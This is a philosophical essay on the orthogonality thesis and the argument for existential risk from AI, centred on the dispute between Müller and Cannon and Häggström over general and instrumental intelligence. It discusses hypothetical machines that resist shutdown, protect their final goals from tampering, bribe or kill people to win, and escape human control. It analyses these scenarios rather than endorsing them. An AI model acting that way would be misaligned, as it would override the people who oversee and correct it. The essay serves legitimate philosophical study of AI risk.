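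The book keeps the older definition as well. Danaher, in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)*, reads the book's orthogonality thesis as being about efficiency and skill at means-end reasoning, as in the 2012 paper. The forum post *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* identifies three conceptions of intelligence in the book. On page 22, intelligence is the ability to perform most or all cognitive tasks that humans can. On pages 70 and 76, it is a single measurable quantity, something like general mental effectiveness. On page 107, where Bostrom states the orthogonality thesis, it is skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning.

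An argument that moves from one meaning of a word to another needs a reason to think that what is true of the first is also true of the second.

Two details of the 2014 definition make it less demanding than it looks. The word "virtually" allows exceptions, much as "more or less" does in the orthogonality thesis. The definition also concerns only performance. Bostrom leaves open how a superintelligence would work inside and whether it would be conscious, although he notes that consciousness might matter a great deal for some moral questions. A machine could therefore qualify by giving better answers than ours to moral questions, whether or not it acted on them.

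### The charge of invalidity

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard case for AI risk works only by switching between two meanings of "intelligence". They reconstruct the case like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it could lead to human extinction.

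They call the first premise the singularity claim, after a common name for the moment when machines become superintelligent. They think both premises are true on the right interpretation, but object that each requires a different interpretation of "intelligence".

Häggström traces the idea behind the singularity claim back at least to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip us and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. Müller and Cannon introduce the claim with I. J. Good's 1965 description of a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. They call this general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The orthogonality thesis instead uses what they call instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal without reflecting on the goal.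 They trace this notion to decision theory and note that in the usual AI models, someone supplies the objectives, which stay fixed however good the system becomes at achieving them. *Unsocial Intelligence* calls the underlying idea the "instrumentality thesis" and describes it as a widespread assumption in discussions of human-level AI.

Müller and Cannon mark the two meanings with the subscripts *g* and *i*. The first premise is about superintelligence*g*, the second is about intelligence*i*, and the conclusion is about a machine that has both. Each premise may be true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. It would be the same mistake as arguing that anyone can lift a white suitcase because anyone can lift a light suitcase and a white suitcase is light.

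A defender might answer that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon anticipate this and reply that the orthogonality thesis would then hold only for the instrumental part. They are right about the logic, because the rest of general intelligence might exclude goals that the instrumental part allows. Similarly, a surgeon needs steady hands, and someone with steady hands may faint at the sight of blood, but it doesn't follow that a surgeon may faint at the sight of blood.

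They then try using one meaning throughout.

| Meaning in the singularity claim | Meaning in the orthogonality thesis | Müller and Cannon's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| General | Instrumental | Both premises are true, but the argument is invalid |
| General | General | Valid, but the orthogonality thesis is no longer credible |
| Instrumental | Instrumental | Valid, but such a machine would not be general enough to threaten humanity |

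In the second row, Müller and Cannon's evidence is that people reflect on their goals. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see it as a poor way to spend a life, and stop. Müller and Cannon would expect an intellect far beyond ours to be capable of this too. A defender of orthogonality could reply that the machine would be unable to reflect on its goals, that it could but wouldn't, that it would reflect but never revise them, or that it would revise them but not act on the result. Because humans sometimes reflect, revise and act accordingly, they think each of these replies would need substantial new arguments.

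The human evidence shows that a general intelligence can revise its goals, but not that every general intelligence must. The orthogonality thesis requires only that a general intelligence could exist that doesn't revise its goals. Müller and Cannon read the thesis more strongly, as denying any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals. But Bostrom's wording is about which goals an agent has. An agent could be very good at reflecting on its goals and still end up with a bizarre one, unless reflection always leads away from bizarre goals, which is close to what the moral realist has to prove.

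### The soldier, the general and the Go program

The third row concerns what instrumental intelligence can do without help. Müller and Cannon grant that a purely instrumental superintelligence is possible. In one sense it already exists, since programs such as AlphaZero play Go far better than any human. Those programs don't threaten anyone, because they have no information about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, a chess or Go program would have to learn that there is a world outside the game, and that electricity, money and its opponents' health all affect its chances of winning.

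The AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagines a chess computer that discovers all this. Müller and Cannon reply that it has left its original "frame", the set of things it treats as relevant to its problem, and that moving between frames is a mark of general intelligence. An adult playing chess with a small child can leave the frame of the game, remember that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

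Müller and Cannon's main illustration compares a foot soldier with a general. The foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, and his problem never changes much from "fight and stay alive". The general has to keep redefining the problem as the battle develops, and may decide to lose the battle in order to win the war. Müller and Cannon think that an AI would have to be like the general to threaten humanity. They ask what would stop an AI that can redefine its problem in this way from also considering whether its goal is worth having.

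The question is reasonable, but the general doesn't quite illustrate it. She gives up the battle because she still wants to win the war, so every change of frame serves the same end. This is first-rate instrumental reasoning on Bostrom's definition. She would be a better example if she asked whether her side deserved to win. Plenty of capable generals presumably never ask this, and it is hard to see how asking would help them win.

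The example of the adult at the chessboard has a similar problem. She lets the child win because she already cares more about the child's enjoyment than about the game. Another parent might think just as broadly, decide that children need to learn how hard the world is, and play to crush the child. Both have widened the frame beyond the game, but they have different goals.

Müller and Cannon next imagine a hugely improved Go program and list the thoughts it could supposedly have. It could think that it would win if it bribed its opponent, and so should rob a bank. It could also think that it can't win if someone turns it off, that dominating the world would help, and that it should kill all humans to improve its chances. But it supposedly could not think, for example, that winning by superior play is more honorable than winning by bribery, that it is responsible for its actions, that keeping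 a promise is better than breaking one, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. The division between the two lists seems arbitrary to them.

Bostrom's thesis allows an intelligent machine to think about ethics as well as about how to win, and a line between the two would be arbitrary. A machine that can predict whether a Go player will take a bribe, for example, must know a good deal about honor. The thesis requires that the machine could think about honor without being moved by it. Some of the difficulty also comes from the word "should", which Müller and Cannon use in both of their lists of thoughts. In the machine's thought that it should rob a bank, "should" means that robbing a bank would help it win, but when Müller and Cannon write that stabbing someone hurts and one should therefore avoid it, they mean something that doesn't depend on the machine's goal.

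### Relativism or missing motivation

Müller and Cannon consider two assumptions that might repair the argument, and ask anyone who relies on them to say so. The first is a kind of relativism on which no goal is better than any other. People who think they are evaluating their goals would then be mistaken, because one can only compare two goals by the standard of a third. Even a general intelligence would discover nothing by reflecting on its goals, so the orthogonality thesis would hold for it. But according to Müller and Cannon, people who warn of existential risk could then mean only that extinction is bad by their own standards, and couldn't argue with someone who welcomed it.

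Häggström calls this "a pretty bad straw man". He is very skeptical about moral realism, yet he discusses the merits of ethical positions almost every day. He cites the philosopher Simon Blackburn, who holds that moral statements express attitudes rather than describe independent facts, but is as certain as any realist that it is wrong to stomp on babies. A defender of orthogonality also probably does not need relativism, because a moral realist can hold that making paperclips is objectively worthless and that a machine might do it anyway.

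Such a realist would rely on the second repair, that the machine might have moral insight but no moral motivation. Müller and Cannon allow that this is possible, and ask whether there can be moral insight without moral motivation, whether a superintelligence could have no motivation at all, and whether a superintelligence without motivation would threaten anyone. Only the first question bears on the paperclip maximizer, which has no moral motivation but is dangerous because it has a powerful motive to make paperclips.

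They also say that with this repair the argument no longer needs the orthogonality thesis. That seems backward, because a superintelligence that understands that its goal is wrong and keeps it would be an example of what the thesis says is possible. Still, their demand for openness is fair. The claim that moral insight can leave an agent unmoved is a substantial claim about motivation, and it does not follow from a definition of intelligence. Bostrom did discuss it in the passages on Hume, but a reader who saw only the two premises would not realize that the argument depended on it.

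Müller and Cannon conclude that no sound argument of this kind for existential risk exists yet. They don't conclude that AI is safe, because highly capable instrumental AI might do enormous damage if people designed or used it badly. They also say that they may have made a mistake.

### Häggström's case for a single meaning

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström defends the third row of the table. He thinks instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises, because a machine that turned the world into paperclips would have to be very good at achieving goals, and instrumental intelligence is just the ability to achieve goals.

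He accepts that ethical reasoning is "clearly a domain of interest", and that a superintelligence under the 2014 definition must therefore be much better at it than we are. But he sees no reason to treat this ability as separate from instrumental intelligence, because he can hardly think of any aspect of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal. A paperclip maximizer, for example, could use its grasp of ethics to win people's trust.

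Häggström's last step needs a separate argument that a machine could reason well about its goal and still keep it. Every ability is useful for some purpose, so the usefulness of moral reasoning doesn't show that a mind can have it without being changed by it. If Railton is right that moral and nonmoral learning depend on each other, moral understanding could be useful and still affect an agent's goals.

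He gives one by going through the four replies that Müller and Cannon list. The first, that a superintelligence would be unable to reflect on its goals, contradicts the definition of superintelligence. The fourth, that it would revise its goals but not act on the revised ones, contradicts what AI researchers mean by a goal, which is whatever the system acts to achieve. The two remaining replies are that it would not reflect on its goals, or that it would reflect on them without revising them.

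Häggström says that a superintelligence would certainly think hard about its instrumental goals, since choosing them well is a large part of intelligence, but he is undecided about whether it would also think about its final goal. People find it useful to consider their lives from outside, and they seem to do this more than other animals, which might suggest that a superintelligence would do it even more. Häggström admits that this extrapolates wildly from a few species, and says that the answer may depend on how people design the machine.

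### Judging a new goal by the old one

His main argument is about what would happen if the machine did reflect on its goal. Suppose a paperclip maximizer considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It needs a standard for comparing the two, and since it hasn't changed its goal yet, that standard is still the number of paperclips. If keeping its goal would lead to a million paperclips and switching would lead to 2,000 paperclips and 90 healthy wetlands, it will keep its goal, even though switching would be far better by the standard of the new goal.

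Bostrom argued in 2012 that most agents would want to protect their final goals for this reason, and Häggström calls this "goal integrity". *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) likewise says that an instrumentally rational paperclip maximizer will by default want to stop others from tampering with its final goal.

The same reasoning sometimes favors changing a final goal. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI, which can read the paperclip maximizer's source code, captures it and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor comes across. If it obeys, the captor will make and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips the size of Kebnekaise, a Swedish mountain. Obeying would lead to more paperclips, so the machine rewrites its goal. It has reflected on its final goal and given it up, using only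 instrumental reasoning.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. In a critic's simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will stop wanting to paint the wall and never finish. She doesn't press it. She paints on the first day, while she has the goal, and doesn't paint on the second, when she no longer has it. So they think she never fails to take the means to a goal she has at the time.

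The critic replies that Marian makes a mistake when she decides not to press the button. At that moment she still wants a blue wall, and she can see that she won't get one unless she keeps wanting it. Southan answers that once she has abandoned the goal, failing to achieve it doesn't matter, since it is no longer hers.

A participant in the same discussion clarified the dispute with two formulas for what an agent might maximize:

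E[Σ V₀(s_t)]  and  E[Σ V_t(s_t)]

Here s_t is the state of the world at time *t*, V₀ is the agent's present values, V_t is the values it will have at time *t*, and E is the expected value of the sum. An agent that follows the first formula judges the whole future by what it wants now. If it wants paperclips and can make ten tomorrow, it won't drop that goal tonight, because it would then lose those ten paperclips. An agent that follows the second formula judges each day by what it will want on that day, so it would do best to give itself a goal that is very easy to achieve.

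Southan says that his argument assumes neither formula, and he grants that preserving a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. He argues only that an agent that abandons its goal breaks no rule of instrumental rationality. He may be right about the rule, but Häggström is predicting what a machine will do, and Bostrom's definition of intelligence concerns skill at getting results. A machine that ranks plans by how many paperclips will ever exist will rank abandoning its goal below keeping it, whether or not abandoning it would be irrational.

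Southan and colleagues show that whether an agent preserves its goals depends on the kind of goals it has as well as on its intelligence. An agent could want something today without caring whether it goes on wanting it. After reflection, such an agent might give up the goal of making paperclips, but it might equally give up the goal of being kind. An argument that agents are free to change their goals in any direction doesn't help the moral realist, who needs reflection to change them toward moral ones.

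She has a better reply to Häggström. His argument covers changes that the agent chooses after comparing outcomes. As with Fox and Shulman's version, she can say that understanding a moral truth changes what an agent wants without the agent choosing the change.

### Considering a moral claim and accepting it

Häggström's answer to the two lists depends on an ambiguity in "accessible". A thought might be accessible to a machine in the weak sense that the machine can consider whether it is true, or in the strong sense that the machine can also come to accept it. In the weak sense, every thought on both lists is accessible to a superintelligence, because people can consider them all and a superintelligence can do anything people can.

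Strong accessibility is different, because greater intelligence makes some thoughts harder to accept. Häggström's example is that a more intelligent agent is less likely to believe the moon is made of green cheese, since it isn't. So if the Go program never accepts that killing all humans has negative utility, that might be because of its intelligence. He says that for a machine whose only goal is to win at Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins. If killing everyone wouldn't change the number of wins, it would have zero utility, and the claim that it has negative utility would be false.

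He sees human flexibility the same way. People try out different aims partly because they don't know what they want, while the machine knows exactly what it wants. The closest human example he can think of is a drug addict who robs his old mother to buy his next shot of heroin.

Müller and Cannon could fairly object that this changes the subject. When they wrote that killing all humans has negative utility, they presumably didn't mean that it would make the machine win fewer games of Go. Häggström recognizes this problem and offers two readings that don't depend on the machine's goal. The statement might mean that killing everyone breaks more of the Ten Commandments, or that it lowers the total of pleasure minus suffering. The machine could accept the statement on either reading and still consider it irrelevant to its goal.

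The four thoughts below come from Müller and Cannon's list of inaccessible thoughts. They show how much a machine whose only goal is to win at Go could accept without its goal changing.

| Thought | Whether the Go machine could accept it |
|---|---|
| World domination may cause suffering | Yes, as a prediction about people |
| Stabbing someone hurts them, so one should avoid it | The first half, as a fact about bodies; the second half only if "should" doesn't refer to its own goal |
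| Consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones | Yes, because inconsistent goals would waste its efforts |
| Some things are more important than winning at Go | Only if importance doesn't depend on its own goal |

The truth of the thoughts in the second and fourth rows depends on whether there is an objective "should" or an objective kind of importance. If there is, the thoughts may be true, and an extremely intelligent machine would have some tendency to accept them. Häggström's example of the moon then counts against his argument, because a better reasoner should be better at accepting truths as well as rejecting falsehoods.

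He admits that if moral realism and his two further conditions about moral knowledge and motivation hold, most of his reasoning about goals fails, and the machine would give up both its paperclip goal and its narrow way of judging goals. For the same reason, he finds "a bit of circularity" in his assumption that a machine could have a stable final goal of making paperclips.

Häggström shows that both premises of the argument for AI risk can be stated in terms of instrumental intelligence, which answers the charge that the argument changes the meaning of "intelligence" halfway through. The realist's objection remains, because whether the second premise is then true still depends on moral knowledge and motivation.

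### How much moral understanding the risk argument needs

Müller and Cannon discussed their paper with readers in an online forum soon after it appeared. One reader objected that few people who worry about AI think a superintelligence would definitely be out of human control, and that the possibility is enough. They agreed that they had meant "definitely" and that the argument might not need it. They also offered a new version of the argument with one premise about a single machine: there is a realistic prospect of a superintelligent AI that is out of human control and can have any goals.

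This version is plainly valid, since it doesn't combine claims about two kinds of intelligence. The dispute is then about whether a single machine could be general enough to escape control and still keep its goal, whatever that goal was. Müller and Cannon doubted it, suggesting that purely instrumental intelligence would be very limited, and that a machine general enough to pose an existential threat would also reflect on its goals.

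Several readers thought that reflection wouldn't be enough. One, a moral realist, granted that the machine could have most of the "inaccessible" thoughts, but asked why knowing that it is wrong to make paperclips would change what it does. Another imagined being told, on excellent evidence, that everyone alive is in a secret prison, that the people around him are unconscious simulations, and that all the prisoners will go free if White wins a certain game of Go but will be tortured forever if Black wins. He would then bribe, cheat and seize power to help White, and appeals to honorable play wouldn't change his mind, even though he could understand every thought on the second list. The story shows that the two lists don't separate clever agents from limited ones. It doesn't show that anyone could value Go for its own sake, because he wants White to win only to save the prisoners.

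A third reader pointed out that someone could be brilliant at moving between frames and use that skill to find the best case for what they already believe. Müller and Cannon conceded that judging goals might require some goal that stays fixed, and that they had no theory of how such judgments work. Without such a theory, they can't explain why a machine that questions its goal of making paperclips would arrive at a better one.

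How much the machine must understand about morality depends on how the risk argument describes the machine. To escape human control, it would need to predict what people will do because they think it right. It can do this by treating morality as a fact about people, just as an atheist historian can study a village's religious fasts without sharing the villagers' faith.

The 2014 definition is stricter, because the machine has to be much better than humans at moral reasoning itself. Suppose a hospital's ethics committee asks the machine whether to give some patients in a drug trial a placebo. The machine could work out which considerations the committee had missed and which arguments its members would accept after a year of careful thought. A report of those arguments might be better than any the committee had ever seen, even though the machine was only predicting people.

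But if there are moral truths that no amount of human reflection would reach, a machine couldn't discover them by predicting people. To greatly exceed us at discovering moral truths, it would have to investigate morality directly, and someone who thinks that full understanding always motivates would then expect its goals to change. On this reading, the 2014 definition is in tension with Bostrom's conditional reply to the realist, because the reply allows for a machine that lacks the faculty needed to grasp moral facts fully, while the definition seems to require one that grasps them better than we do.

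Bostrom can ease the tension by making moral discovery one of the exceptions that "virtually all" allows. This is less arbitrary than it sounds, because the exception makes no difference to the danger. Dung remarks in a note that an AI could plausibly overpower humanity by being superior in some strategically important domains, without being a superintelligence at all. An argument that used only this idea would run as follows:

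1. People may build an AI so good at engineering, strategy and persuasion that they could not control it.
2. An AI with those abilities could have more or less any final goal.
3. So people may build an AI that they can't control and that has a goal incompatible with human survival.

The argument refers to the same abilities throughout, so it does not switch between two meanings of intelligence. Its conclusion still goes slightly beyond its premises, because the second premise is only that a bad goal is possible, and a risk requires some real chance that the AI people build would have one. No definition of intelligence could fix this, because the missing step is from possibility to probability.

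This version depends on whether an agent can have strategic ability without moral insight. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, distinguish researchers who think of intelligence as a single universal capacity from those who think of it as many capacities, each suited to its own setting. They call the first group realists, in a sense unrelated to moral realism, and the second pluralists. A desert ant finds its way home by tracking the distance and direction it has traveled, which works very well on featureless ground but would fail badly in a forest. A pluralist sees no single scale on which to compare the ant with an animal that uses landmarks.

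Müller and Cannon's reasoning suits the first picture better. If a superintelligence has more of the same capacity that lets people reflect on their lives, one would expect it to reflect more. On the pluralist picture, skill at strategy might help with ethics no more than the ant's method helps among trees. But a defender of the risk argument who adopts pluralism also makes it harder to believe in Good's machine, which surpasses people at everything. The version of the argument about strategic abilities fits pluralism best, because it requires only a few abilities.

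Some later writers have not treated the charge as serious. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) states the orthogonality thesis in the usual way and refers readers to Müller and Cannon in a note. Dung, who replies to them directly, notes that they reject the thesis only under the meaning of "intelligence" that they think the risk argument needs.
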